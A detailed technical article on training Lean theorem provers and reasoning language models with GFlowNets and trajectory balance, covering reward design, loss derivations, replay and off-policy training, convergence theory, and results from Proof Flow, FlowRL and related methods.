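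A reward of 0 or 1 gives no guidance until the prover finishes a proof, and Ho and colleagues worried that it would penalize promising attempts that ran out of budget. They therefore used a second model to score unfinished proofs. In a sampler, this partial credit gives unfinished proofs a share of the output for as long as the credit remains. Suppose the base model succeeds on 10% of attempts, a third of its failures are unfinished proofs, and each of those gets a tenth of the reward of a finished one. The filtered target then puts 23% of its probability on unfinished proofs. Reward maximization has a real advantage here, because at its optimum a maximizer with the same rewards would write only finished proofs. A designer who wants the guidance but also wants a sampler to target only finished proofs can reduce the credit to zero before training ends.

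### Many scripts for one proof

A mathematician would regard two scripts that differ only in variable names as the same proof, but the uniform and filtered targets treat such duplicates very differently. Suppose C can be written as 98 equally likely scripts, while A and B have one each. The uniform target gives C 98% of the probability. The filtered target still gives C 5%, because its 98 scripts share the 0.005 that the base model assigned to C in total.

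Sharpening does the opposite and favours proofs with one standard wording. If A has 100 equally likely spellings and B and C have one each, squaring the filtered probability of every script and renormalizing leaves A with 20% in total and raises B to 72%. Of the targets in the table, only the filtered and tilted ones are unaffected by how a proof's probability is divided among its spellings.

Tactic order also creates duplicates. A proof that closes four independent goals can close them in 24 orders. Tsui, Ye and colleagues point out in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness, weights an object by the number of ways to build it. A GFlowNet's target depends only on the reward of the finished object, so in principle it could count all 24 orders as one proof. The model would then have to treat equal proof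 states as the same state and learn how it might have reached each one. Ho and colleagues judged that too difficult and unstable, and included the full history of tactics in every state, so each order counts as a separate proof.

### Proofs with unnecessary parts

Even after duplicates are merged, a target distribution may include proofs that use unnecessary lemmas. This matters if the samples are supposed to show which different sets of lemmas are enough, but not if someone just wants one accepted proof.

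Tsui and colleagues prove that rewards of the usual kind can't solve this problem in general. They consider a verifier that accepts or rejects each subset of a finite collection. The verifier is monotone, which means adding elements to an accepted set never makes the verifier reject it. A minimal witness is an accepted set with no smaller accepted set inside it. The aim is to sample all the minimal witnesses and nothing else.

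Their theorem concerns "local" rewards, which depend only on the proposed set and the verifier's verdict on that set. For any such reward and any collection of at least three elements, there is a problem with two or more minimal witnesses on which the reward-proportional target contains the wrong sets. The proof needs only two problems, which one can picture with lemmas a, b and d:

1. In the first problem, a and b together prove the theorem, and so does d alone. The minimal witnesses are {a, b} and {d}.
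2. In the second problem, a alone is enough, and so is d alone. The minimal witnesses are {a} and {d}.

The verifier accepts {a, b} in both problems, so a local reward must give it the same weight in both. If that weight is zero, the sampler misses a minimal witness in the first problem, and if it is positive, the sampler produces a redundant set in the second.

A penalty on size leaves the reward local, so the theorem still applies. The difficulty is again the number of sets. With 14 elements, 2,047 larger sets contain a given minimal witness of size 3. If each extra element halves the weight, together they have about 85 times its weight. If each extra element cuts the weight to a tenth, the larger sets have less than twice the weight of the witness, but a minimal witness of size 4 then gets only a hundredth of the weight of one of size 2.

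Experiments by Tsui and colleagues support this. They used logic formulas with 14 variables and about 18 minimal witnesses each. A GFlowNet with the best size penalty they found recovered 4.3 witnesses on average, and only 7% of its accepted proposals were minimal. PPO, a reward-maximizing algorithm, proposed only minimal sets when given a size penalty, but it found an average of 1.3. Their own method, which credits each accepted set with what a group of samples would lose without it, recovered 12.1. The theorem also covers reward maximization and objectives such as pass@k that depend only on the success rate, so it is not a reason to prefer them to sampling.

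Tsui and colleagues don't list theorem proving among their applications, and Lean scripts don't fit their assumptions well because an extra tactic can break a working proof. Sets of lemmas fit better, because a theorem that follows from some lemmas still follows when more are available. The filtered target has the same weakness there, for a simpler reason. A language model gives every string some probability, so proofs with unnecessary lemmas always keep some probability.

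To train a sampler to produce only minimal sets of lemmas, a designer could have Lean recheck each accepted set with one lemma removed at a time, and reward the set only if every removal breaks the proof. If the verifier is monotone, so that adding lemmas never breaks a proof, a sampler that matched this reward would produce exactly the minimal sets. This requires one extra check for each lemma in an accepted set.

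## Training the sampler: flows, trajectory balance and replay

The filtered target specifies how often each complete proof should appear, but a prover writes one tactic at a time and must choose the first before the rest of the proof exists. A GFlowNet converts the target over complete proofs into a probability for every step.

### Flow through a graph of partial proofs

Think of a graph whose nodes are partial proofs and whose edges are tactics. The root is the bare theorem, and the terminal nodes are finished attempts. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, compare the target weights to water in a network of pipes. An amount Z enters at the root, and an amount R(x), the weight of the attempt x, leaves at each terminal node. In between, no water appears or disappears. If F(s) is the flow through state s, then

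Σ F(s″ → s) = F(s) = Σ F(s → s′),

where the left sum runs over the states that lead to s and the right sum over the states that follow it.

In the earlier example, the filtered weights are 0.08 for proof A, 0.015 for B and 0.005 for C. A starts with one tactic, and B and C both start with another. Leaving failures aside, a flow of 0.10 enters at the root. Of this, 0.08 goes towards A and 0.02 goes through the tactic that B and C share, before splitting into 0.015 for B and 0.005 for C. A policy that picks each tactic in proportion to its flow picks A's first tactic 80% of the time and the shared tactic 20% of the time. After the shared tactic, it continues to B 75% of the time and to C 25% of the time. It therefore samples A, B and C with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, which is the filtered target.

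The flow through a state is therefore the total weight of all accepted proofs that begin with the steps leading to it, which is the sum described in the background section as too large to compute. It equals the probability that the base model writes those steps, times the probability that it then completes the proof. If the base model picks A's first tactic in 40% of attempts and completes a fifth of those, the flow is 0.08. For a real theorem nobody knows these numbers, so training has to estimate them or avoid needing them.

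### From flow conservation to a loss

Two policies follow from the flows. The forward policy P_F(s′ | s) = F(s → s′) / F(s) is the prover itself. The backward policy P_B(s | s′) = F(s → s′) / F(s′) is the fraction of the flow into s′ that came through s. Together they give

F(s) · P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) · P_B(s | s′).

Now write this equation for every step of one complete trajectory and multiply. Each intermediate flow appears once on both sides and cancels, which leaves only the flow at the root and the reward at the end:

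Z · ∏ P_F = R(x) · ∏ P_B.

Trajectory balance takes logarithms and penalizes the squared difference:

L(τ) = (log Z + Σ log P_F − log R(x) − Σ log P_B)².

The quantity in brackets is the residual, δ. It is positive when the policy samples the trajectory too often for its reward, and negative when it samples it too rarely. The appendix to *Proof Flow*, by Ho and colleagues, prints log R and log P_F with the same sign. Implementing the loss as printed would make high-reward proofs rare.

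If the loss is zero on every trajectory, the policy samples exactly from the target distribution. Summing the balance equations over all trajectories that end in x shows that Z times the probability that the policy produces x equals R(x), because the backward probabilities of those trajectories sum to 1. The policy therefore produces x with probability R(x)/Z.

Earlier GFlowNet losses enforced flow conservation at single states or single steps. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) points out that these losses need many updates before a mismatch at the end of a trajectory affects the choices at its start. Trajectory balance adjusts every step at once. When Whitammer and colleagues tested it on generating antimicrobial peptides, its best 100 sequences had a mean reward of 0.85, against 0.78 for the older losses, and were more diverse.

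### Why a full history removes the backward policy

If the graph merged different tactic orders that lead to the same proof state, that state would have several parents. P_B would then have to assign a probability to each parent, using either a fixed rule or a second trained model.

The full tactic history that Ho and colleagues keep in every state avoids this, because every state then has exactly one parent. The graph is a tree, P_B equals 1, its logarithm is 0, and the loss shrinks to

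L(y) = (log Z(x) + log π(y | x) − log R(y))².

Here log π(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of all tactics in the script. Whole-proof generation doesn't need this technique, because a text written from left to right can be generated by only one sequence of steps.

A tree has only one route to each object, so it also removes the freedom to choose a backward policy. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) notes that each fixed backward policy has a single optimal forward policy, and proposes a "guided" loss that uses this freedom to shift credit towards useful shared substructures by choosing among the routes to an object.

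### The three proofs before and after training

As in the previous section, a failure y has weight base(y) · e^−15, so Z is still 0.10 to six decimal places. Training starts from the base model. If log Z is already correct, the initial residuals are as follows.

| Output | Probability at the start | Residual at the start | Probability at the target | Residual at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
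| A | 0.08 | −2.30 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | 0.015 | −2.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.005 | −2.30 | 0.05 | 0 |
| All failures | 0.90 | +12.70 | 0.000003 | 0 |

All three proofs start with a residual of ln 0.10 = −2.30, because the base model writes each of them ten times too rarely. When A reaches its target probability of 0.80, its residual is ln 0.10 + ln 0.80 − ln 0.08 = 0. At the start, a failed attempt contributes 12.70² = 161 to the loss and a correct one only 5.3, so failures make up more than 99% of the average loss.

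This is less serious than it looks, because changing log Z shifts every residual by the same amount. When the samples come from the current policy, that shift changes the noise in the policy's update but not the average update. The difference of 15 between a proof and a failure drives the policy.

### Learning or estimating log Z

Z differs from theorem to theorem, and one of the two common ways to get it is to learn it. Whitammer and colleagues train log Z directly and recommend a higher learning rate for it than for the policy (0.1 against 0.001 in their grid experiments). A prover needs a separate value for each theorem, so Ho and colleagues predict log Z with a linear layer that takes the policy's final hidden states for the initial goal and is trained along with the policy. With the filtered target, the layer's output also estimates how hard the theorem is for the base model.

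The other way is to sample K attempts at the same theorem and average:

log Ẑ = (1/K) Σ [log R(yᵢ) − log π(yᵢ | x)].

When the policy matches the target, every term in this average equals log Z, wherever the samples come from. Until then, an estimate from the current policy's samples is too low on average, by exactly the reverse KL divergence between policy and target. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) describes the implementation, which treats the estimate as a constant when computing gradients.

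If one of ten attempts at the start of training is A and the other nine fail, the averaged estimate is −13.5, far below the true −2.30. A then has a residual of −13.5 and each failure has one of +1.5, so the update strongly raises the probability of A and slightly lowers that of each failure. If all ten attempts fail, the estimate is −15, all residuals are zero and the model learns nothing, as in GRPO.

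The two methods differ when all attempts succeed. Suppose the policy has drifted to writing A 98% of the time and B 1% of the time, and a batch contains A, A and B. GRPO's reward scores are all zero, but trajectory balance gives residuals of +0.97 for each A and −1.94 for B, so its update moves probability from A to B.

### Credit within a long proof

A drawback of trajectory balance is that it uses one number, the residual, to adjust every tactic in the script. If a ten-tactic attempt fails at the last step, the update also lowers the probability of the nine good tactics, and this averages out only over many samples. Whitammer and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting gradients can be noisy.

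Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability*, apply the balance equation to pieces of a trajectory. For the piece from state s_m to state s_n, their subtrajectory balance loss is

(log F(s_m) + Σ log P_F − log F(s_n) − Σ log P_B)²,

where the network now also estimates the flow F at intermediate states. A ten-step trajectory has 55 such pieces. The loss averages over them and weights a piece of length ℓ by λ^ℓ. As λ approaches 0, only single steps count, and as λ grows without limit, only the complete trajectory does. Short pieces give less noisy gradients but depend on flow estimates that may be wrong. The extra cost is small, because one pass through the network supplies the numbers for all the pieces. More recently, *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training*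 (2026) used similar balance conditions on pieces to train a separate network that evaluates partial objects.

Hu and colleagues removed the need for the flow network in their work on language models. If the model may stop at any state, the flow there must equal the reward for stopping divided by the probability of stopping, which the policy already gives. This suits free text better than Lean. A Lean script that stops with an open goal gets only the tiny failure reward, so the flow through a promising state would depend on getting an equally tiny stopping probability right. Ho and colleagues used plain trajectory balance on theorems with known proofs of at most three tactics, where credit assignment is a minor problem.

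### Replay, temperature and known proofs

Suppose the policy writes A almost always and B and C each once in a million attempts, and the learned log Z has settled at ln 0.08 instead of ln 0.10. The residual of A is ln 0.08 + ln 1 − ln 0.08 = 0. Nearly every sample therefore has zero loss, and training appears to have converged even though the policy almost never writes two of the three proofs. The residual of B is about −12.1, but it won't show up in the loss until a batch contains B.

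Here trajectory balance has a practical advantage. Its minimum doesn't depend on where the samples come from, provided that they can include every output. Training can therefore be off-policy, which means that it can use attempts that the current policy did not write. Practitioners draw on several sources:

- **Replay buffer.** The program stores old attempts and reuses them. Ho and colleagues draw a batch from the buffer with probability 0.5.
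- **Changed temperature.** Sampling at a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tactics more common. For filling in missing sentences of stories, Hu and colleagues used temperatures between 0.5 and 2. Ho and colleagues applied a temperature between 0.25 and 1 to two thirds of their fresh attempts, which has the opposite effect. It favours tactics that the policy already prefers, perhaps a sensible choice when most tactics cause an error, but it adds no exploration.
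- **Known proofs.** Ho and colleagues add the human-written proof to each batch of five sampled attempts. Hu and colleagues started the buffer for their arithmetic task with 50 worked solutions.
- **Random actions.** Madan and colleagues mix a small share of uniformly random actions into the policy. This works on small grids, but a random string is almost never a valid tactic.

For the filtered target, one training step then runs as follows.

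1. Pick a theorem and, with some probability, take K stored attempts at it from the buffer. Otherwise sample K new ones, running every tactic in Lean. Add a known proof if there is one.
2. Compute log R for each attempt: its log-probability under the frozen base model, minus 15 if Lean did not accept it.
3. Compute log π for each attempt under the current policy at temperature 1, including attempts from the buffer or from a different temperature.
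4. Get log Z from the linear layer or from the batch average.
5. Square the residuals, average them and take a gradient step.
6. Store the new attempts with their log R. Don't store log π for reuse, since the policy has changed.

Like standard training, step 5 deliberately leaves out the part of the gradient that accounts for how the policy determines which trajectories it samples. Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) show in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* that, with this part included, the policy could lower its average loss by avoiding trajectories with large residuals. B would then become even rarer. The paper's method includes this part with its sign reversed, but only for trajectories with negative residuals, which gives a neglected trajectory an extra upward push proportional to its squared residual. In a simplified model with a separate parameter for every trajectory, this method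 has the same single equilibrium as trajectory balance. It converged faster than trajectory balance on the paper's benchmarks, which did not include theorem proving, but it can't help a proof that never enters a batch.

Another option is to replace the squared residual with a different function of the residual δ. With samples from the current policy, the trajectory balance loss, scaled as δ²/2, has the same average gradient as reverse KL. Fawkes and Hartford derive a loss whose average gradient matches in the same way for each divergence in a large family. For forward KL, the loss is e^(−δ) + δ − 1.

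| Case | Residual | Trajectory balance | Forward-KL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure at the start | +12.7 | 81 | 11.7 |
| Correct proof at the start | −2.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Lost proof B | −12.1 | 74 | about 187,000 |

The forward-KL version responds very weakly to surplus failures and very strongly to a lost proof. Fawkes and Hartford found that losses of this type discovered more of the high-reward regions in a synthetic grid and kept language models' outputs more varied. The last row also suggests a risk that one replayed proof could outweigh everything else in a batch. A later section covers the different method that Kruszewski and colleagues use to penalize lost proofs in Lean.

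### Separating search from training

Off-policy training also saves time. A language model generates attempts slowly, token by token, but scoring a finished attempt takes a single pass. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025), most GPUs only generate and score responses, using slightly outdated copies of the policy, while one GPU trains continuously on the shared buffer. The training GPU samples either from the most recent responses or from the whole buffer, where it can favour high rewards. The method uses the batch estimate of log Z with 20 responses per prompt to reduce noise.

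A 1-billion-parameter model initially solved 40.3% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Training it with the system took 82 minutes on four GPUs and raised the score to 54.6% on average. The only reward-maximizing method with a comparable score needed nearly 50 times as long. The checker compared final answers, so the task was much easier than writing Lean proofs.

Stale data hurt performance. On the mathematics task, the best settings took 95% of the training data from the latest synchronization. On a summarization task, the win rate fell from 0.82 to 0.67 when the share of recent data went from 50% to 40%. Faster search also sometimes reduced variety. When GPT-2 was trained to find prompts that elicit toxic text, using four GPUs cut the time from 11.9 hours to 1.7, but the average distance between prompts fell from 0.65 to 0.42. With 64 GPUs, it rose only to 0.49.

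Training also became unstable when β, which sets how strongly the target favours correct answers, fell to about 0.003. This may be because the residuals of a correct and an incorrect answer initially differ by 1/β, and the loss squares this difference. The difference is 15 for the Lean floor of e^−15, but 333 at β = 0.003. A designer who wants a target close to the filtered one has to either accept large residuals early on or lower β gradually, as Bartoldson and colleagues did.

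Fawkes and Hartford report that the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 were trained with a variant of this loss. The variant replaces the batch estimate of log Z with the average reward, and it measures change from the policy that generated the data instead of from a fixed base model. Because this reference moves with the policy, nothing pulls the model back towards the original proportions if errors build up over many rounds.

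### What theory guarantees

No real training run reaches zero loss on every trajectory. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, work out what a small loss implies. Add the forward and reverse KL divergences between the policy's outputs and the target. For trajectory balance, this sum is at most

c · √(κ · average squared residual).

Here c is the total absolute difference between the policy's and the target's trajectory probabilities, and is at most 2. The coverage factor κ measures how much the training data under-represents the trajectories to which the policy and the target assign different probabilities.

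The policy that almost never samples B and C shows why κ matters. On samples from that policy, the average squared residual is only about 0.0003, but κ is about 375,000 and the bound is 4.0. The true sum of the divergences is 2.4. If the training data contained A, B and C equally often, κ would be 1.5 and the average squared residual would be about 90, making the problem obvious. A falling loss curve is therefore weak evidence of a good sampler unless the batches include proofs that the policy tends to undersample.

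The same analysis gives a convergence rate. After T updates with a suitably shrinking step size, the expected loss is at most a constant times ε² + 1/T, and the expected sum of the divergences is at most a constant times ε + 1/√T. Apart from ε, halving the bound on the divergence takes four times as many updates. The result requires four conditions:

- The training data covers the disagreements, so that κ stays bounded.
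- The loss is smooth in the parameters.
- Every direction in parameter space that affects the residuals at all affects them by some minimum amount, so the gradient can't fade while a correctable error remains.
- The sampling distribution changes slowly enough, relative to the progress of training, that new errors don't appear faster than updates remove old ones.

Replay, tempering and a fixed share of exploratory samples help with the last condition, which gives these practices some theoretical support. ε is the part of the residuals that no small change in the parameters can reduce. It is zero for a model with a separate table entry for every state, but its size for a language model is unknown. Hu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions need checking for neural networks in practice. Coverage is the most doubtful condition for a prover, because the proofs missing from the training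 data are usually ones nobody has found.

### What the alternatives cost per theorem

Monte Carlo methods can draw from the same target without any training, but they start afresh for every theorem.

| Method | Work for a new theorem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | About 1/Z attempts by the base model per proof | Exact samples |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | A long chain of edits, each with a model score and a Lean check | Exact only in the limit of a long chain |
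| Sequential Monte Carlo | Many partial proofs, extended side by side | Exact only in the limit of many partial proofs |
| Trained sampler | One run of the policy and one Lean check per attempt | Approximate samples, some of them failures |

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one script, proposes a change and accepts or rejects it by a rule that makes the chain visit scripts in the target proportions. If each proposal is a fresh script from the base model, the rule accepts exactly the correct ones, and the chain needs as much compute as rejection sampling. Small edits could need less, but most of them break a proof, so the chain can hardly get from A to B through valid scripts alone. Hu and colleagues likewise object that, for language in general, good proposals are hard to design when the target has several separate peaks, and sampling may take prohibitively long for each new input.

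Sequential Monte Carlo fits Lean better. It extends a population of partial proofs by one tactic at a time, drops those that cause errors and copies promising ones in their place. Choosing which to copy requires an estimate of the chance of finishing the proof from each state. The ideal estimate is the flow F(s) divided by the base model's probability of reaching s, so a network trained with subtrajectory balance could also guide this search.

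Whether training is worthwhile depends on Z and on the number of theorems. Ho and colleagues trained for 2,000 gradient steps with five sampled or replayed attempts per step, so they needed at most 10,000 fresh attempts. Rejection sampling with 10,000 attempts would yield about 1,000 exact samples for theorems that the base model proves one time in ten, but only about one for theorems that it proves once in 10,000 tries. Amortization could therefore help most on hard theorems. But an untrained sampler also proves those theorems only once in 10,000 tries, so it has to learn from easier theorems or from proofs from another source.

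## The first GFlowNet-trained prover in Lean

In October 2024, Ho and colleagues fine-tuned a small prover using trajectory balance and existing human proofs. This was the first direct test of GFlowNet training in Lean, and they describe it as a proof of concept.

### A small prover and short theorems

The base model was ReProver, a tactic generator that works on single bytes, which suits Lean's many Unicode symbols. The theorems came from LeanDojo, a benchmark built from mathlib. Ho and colleagues kept only theorems with short proofs made up entirely of tactics and a Lean environment that starts within five seconds. They trained on 1,000 theorems and held out 20, with proofs of one, two and three tactics about equally common. One held-out theorem is that an even number minus an odd number is odd.

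Training ran on a single A100 GPU for 2,000 steps. Each step used one theorem and included its human proof in the batch. Each theorem therefore came up only twice, with at most ten new attempts in total, which left little chance of finding a second proof.

For evaluation, the policy proposed tactics for a best-first search, which repeatedly expands the most promising proof state. The search had 30 seconds per theorem and tried eight tactics per state. ReProver's usual evaluation allows ten minutes and 64 tactics, so these scores measure how well a prover does with very little search.

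### Nearly full credit for unfinished proofs

The log-reward depends on how an attempt ends:

- If it finishes the proof, the log-reward is 0.
- If it ends in a Lean error, the log-reward is −15 + 8 ln((88 − l)/88), where l is the average length of its tactics and 88 is the maximum.
- If every tactic is valid but the proof is unfinished, the log-reward is the sum of p_RM(t | s)/len(t) over its tactics. Here p_RM is ReProver's own score for tactic t in proof state s.

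Suppose an unfinished attempt has three tactics of 20 tokens each, and ReProver gives every token a probability of 0.9. If p_RM is a probability, as the printed formula suggests, each tactic scores 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The log-reward is then 3 × 0.12/20 = 0.018, which makes the reward about 1.02. A finished proof gets a reward of 1, so even maximizing the reward would favor leaving the proof unfinished.

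Dividing by length makes more sense for a log-probability, so that may be what Ho and colleagues meant. If so, the log-reward is 3 × ln 0.9 = −0.32 and the reward is 0.73. An attempt with tactics of the same length that ends in an error gets a reward of about 0.00000004.

Under either reading, the credit is large enough for unfinished proofs to get most of the target's probability. If a theorem has one finished proof and ten unfinished attempts worth 0.73 each, the finished proof gets 12% of the probability. Valid but useless attempts are easy to construct, since one tactic can rewrite an equation and the next can rewrite it back. The reward also has no base-model factor, so the earlier counting argument about failures applies.

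Two of the comparison runs dropped the replay buffer. One kept the partial credit, and the other removed it, giving unfinished attempts the same tiny reward as errors.

### Nine theorems out of twenty

| Prover | Replay | Credit for unfinished proofs | Theorems proved, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReProver before fine-tuning | – | – | 4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | – | 9 |
| Full GFlowNet method | Yes | Yes | 9 |
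| Online-only GFlowNet | No | Yes | 8 |
| Online-only GFlowNet, binary reward | No | No | 9 |

All the fine-tuned provers did at least twice as well as the base model, but GFlowNet training did no better than supervised fine-tuning, which is simpler and more stable. The GFlowNet versions differ by at most one theorem, which is too little to rank them.

The two online-only runs were almost indistinguishable until about step 1,000. Ho and colleagues suggest that this is because partial credit applies only to valid tactics, and the policy wasn't producing any before then. The new input format, which included the full history of tactics, may be why. (They tested the base model with its original format.) If this explanation is right, the sampled attempts in the first half of training were all errors, and the only rewarded proof in each batch was the human one. On such data, trajectory balance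 and supervised fine-tuning have nearly the same optimum, with almost all the probability on the human proof, so it would be unsurprising that the two methods tied.

The full method became unstable at around the same point. Ho and colleagues suspect that the replayed attempts caused this, since only this run used them, and suggest better ways of choosing what to replay. The reward may also have contributed, because the log-reward jumps from about −17 to nearly 0 when the policy first writes a valid but unfinished attempt, and the loss squares the resulting mismatch. But the online-only run with partial credit had the same jump without reported instability, so the reward is unlikely to be the whole cause. Replay did shorten training by 14%.

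The full method and the binary-reward version both reached nine theorems about two thirds of the way through their runs and then got worse. Ho and colleagues suggest that the binary reward discouraged exploration by penalizing incomplete attempts. That can't explain the decline of the full method, which rewarded such attempts generously.

### Why the result says little about sampling

Ho and colleagues included a human proof in every batch to stabilize training, which makes it impossible to tell how much the policy learned from its own attempts. They were working on runs without the human proof and still implementing a reward-maximizing baseline, PPO. Without that baseline, their results can't show whether a GFlowNet samples a wider range of proofs than reinforcement learning does, which was the main reason to try one.

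The scores are also optimistic. The table reports each run's best result on the 20 held-out theorems, which for the GFlowNet runs means the best of about 100 evaluations. A prover with an independent 30% chance of proving each theorem at each evaluation would prove six on average, but its best score in 100 evaluations would typically be 11. Successive checkpoints of a real prover are much more alike, so the true inflation is probably smaller. Still, the untrained base model had no checkpoints to choose from, so the improvement from four theorems to nine may be overstated.

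Most importantly, nobody measured whether the policy matched its target. Every finished proof has a reward of 1, so an accurate sampler would write all finished proofs of a theorem equally often. Sampling a few hundred attempts at one theorem and counting the distinct proofs would have been an easy first check. Best-first search can't replace this check because it stops once it finds one proof.

The experiment does show that researchers can train a Lean prover with trajectory balance on modest hardware. Ho and colleagues expected larger gains from stronger base and reward models and from more search during training. As of early December 2026, no arXiv paper appears to have tested this with a later GFlowNet-trained prover. Kruszewski and colleagues ran much larger distribution-matching experiments in Lean, but with a different loss. *Universality and Convergence of Generative Flows* (2026),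 the closest later work to combine GFlowNets and Lean, uses Lean to verify theorems about generative flows, including results on balance losses.

### Better scores on puzzles, with modest gains in variety

Researchers have tested GFlowNet training more thoroughly on puzzles and on mathematics written in ordinary language. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Flow of Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to sample whole reasoning steps, much as a Lean prover samples tactics. In BlocksWorld, the model plans how to rearrange stacks of coloured blocks. Training used only 15 examples for each plan length. On problems that need six moves, the share with at least one correct plan in 40 attempts was:

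| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PPO after supervised fine-tuning | 24.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.7% |
| Token-level GFlowNet after supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% |
| Flow of Reasoning | 78.4% |

Variety increased much less. The method found an average of 1.33 different correct plans per problem it solved, compared with 1.08 for PPO. On Rubik's Cube problems that take four moves, it solved 10.9% within ten attempts, compared with 0.6% for PPO. On the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, it solved 48%, compared with 29% for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94% without any such training.

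Much of the BlocksWorld gain came from help with exploration. The method rewards promising intermediate moves. It also takes the best attempt in each batch, cuts off the end and tries random continuations. Removing those continuations lowered the six-move score from 78.4% to 53.9%. Removing the intermediate rewards too lowered it to 30.3%, below supervised fine-tuning and not far above PPO, so distribution matching alone can't explain the large gain.

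The intermediate rewards carry a risk similar to the one in *Proof Flow*. Reaching the goal earns 100 points. Each move earns an adjustable weight times −1/log P, where P is the probability the language model gives that move. With a weight of 1, six wrong moves, each with P = 0.94, would earn about 97 points in total. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy drops if the weight is too large.

GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, is closer to theorem proving, and the gains there were smaller. Yu and colleagues raised the share of problems solved in four attempts from 52.7% with supervised fine-tuning to 57.4%. Adding a second model that scored each reasoning step raised it to 62.6%. On PrOntoQA, a logic benchmark that also checks the reasoning, the method got 54.6% of proofs right, compared with 54.0% for STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers much as expert iteration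 does. On problems unlike the training data, the method scored 28.9% and STaR scored 24.6%.

An amortized sampler is useful only if it works on new problems, so Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Do GFlowNets Transfer?*, trained Llama models with GFlowNets on the Game of 24 and tested them on a version with a goal of 42. With one common sampling setting, the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate within 20 attempts rose from 8% to 52% on the original game but only from 40% to 44% on the new one. The number of different solutions per solved problem hardly changed on the new game (1.53 before training and 1.55 after). Results varied a lot with temperature, and the smallest model improved on the new game at some settings. Training used only 20 problems, and the study had no comparison model trained by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so the weak transfer may have little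 to do with GFlowNets.

### FlowRL and its successors

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, brought trajectory balance to long chains of reasoning about mathematics and code. Their loss for an answer y of |y| tokens is

(log Z(x) + [log π(y | x) − log π_base(y | x)] / |y| − 15 r̂)²,

multiplied by a weight that corrects for slightly outdated samples. Here r̂ is the reward scaled within a group of eight attempts, as in GRPO, and a small network predicts log Z.

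Zhu and colleagues divide by |y| to prevent long answers from producing exploding gradients, but this also changes the target. If all answers have L tokens, the loss is zero when the policy is proportional to π_base · exp(15 L r̂). For answers of 1,000 tokens, the multiplier is 15,000 instead of 15, so the target is practically the filtered base model. If lengths vary, two equally good answers can get different weights because one is longer. Training runs of a few hundred steps probably stop well short of either target.

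On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, FlowRL solved 37.4% of problems per attempt and 56.3% within 16 attempts. PPO scored 35.1% and 54.5%, and GRPO 32.8% and 52.3%. FlowRL's lead over PPO was about the same at one attempt as at 16, so these scores are only weak evidence that its solutions were more diverse. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate the variety of solutions to competition problems, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, which came second.

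The mathematics results are less consistent. The table gives average accuracy per attempt on five or six benchmarks, in percent.

| Base model | GRPO | FlowRL | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.5 | 35.6 | GFlowRL: 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38.3 | 48.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.1 | 27.1 | PACED-RL: 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 36.5 | PACED-RL: 40.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.8 | Failed to converge | GFlowRL: 78.3 |
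| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 82.4 | Failed to converge | GFlowRL: 83.4 |

The two Qwen2.5-Math rows come from *Beyond Normalization* (2026), in which Kim, Kim and colleagues ran FlowRL themselves and found it slightly worse than GRPO. They limited answers to 3,072 tokens, while Zhu and colleagues allowed 8,192, so the two results don't directly conflict. But FlowRL's advantage evidently depends on the setup. Even in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, removing the correction for outdated samples cut FlowRL's average on Qwen2.5-7B to 26.7%, well below GRPO.

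Kim and colleagues' method, PACED-RL, uses the predicted log Z to choose training questions. Its target multiplies the weight of correct answers by e²⁰ relative to the previous version of the policy. They show that the best-fitting log Z, divided by 20, is then approximately the policy's current success rate. PACED-RL trains on questions with an estimated success rate near 50% and replays correct answers to questions where the estimate was most wrong.

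This also shows that the network has little to do with the partition function in practice. It estimates an average reward, much like the group average in GRPO. For a question that the policy answers correctly half the time, the fitted value is 0.5, whereas the true log Z divided by 20 would be 0.97. The benefit of PACED-RL seems to come mostly from choosing questions well. On the 7-billion-parameter model, LILO, which also selects questions of medium difficulty, matched PACED-RL's 40.1% but needed four times as many sampled answers.

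Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, replaced the network's predictions with random noise, and FlowRL's average on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 35.6% to 36.2%. They conclude that learning the partition function doesn't explain FlowRL's gains. They also tested FlowRL on an artificial problem with a known target that had three peaks. After 500 steps, its samples were close to uniform and missed the peaks. *Proof Flow* didn't include this kind of check.

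The network also made training less stable. In one FlowRL run, the size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps. GFlowRL replaces the network with the batch average described in the previous section and limits the effect of extreme residuals. Without that limit, its average score with Qwen2.5-7B falls from 40.9% to 37.0%. A language model rated the variety of GFlowRL's solutions at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for FlowRL and 1.2 for GRPO.

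Liu and colleagues share two authors with the original FlowRL team, and their GRPO and FlowRL scores for Qwen2.5-7B are identical to the earlier ones, so that row doesn't independently confirm FlowRL's advantage. Their results on larger models are new. On the largest model, which has 235 billion parameters, GFlowRL trained for 30 steps beat GRPO trained for 100 steps by about one percentage point.

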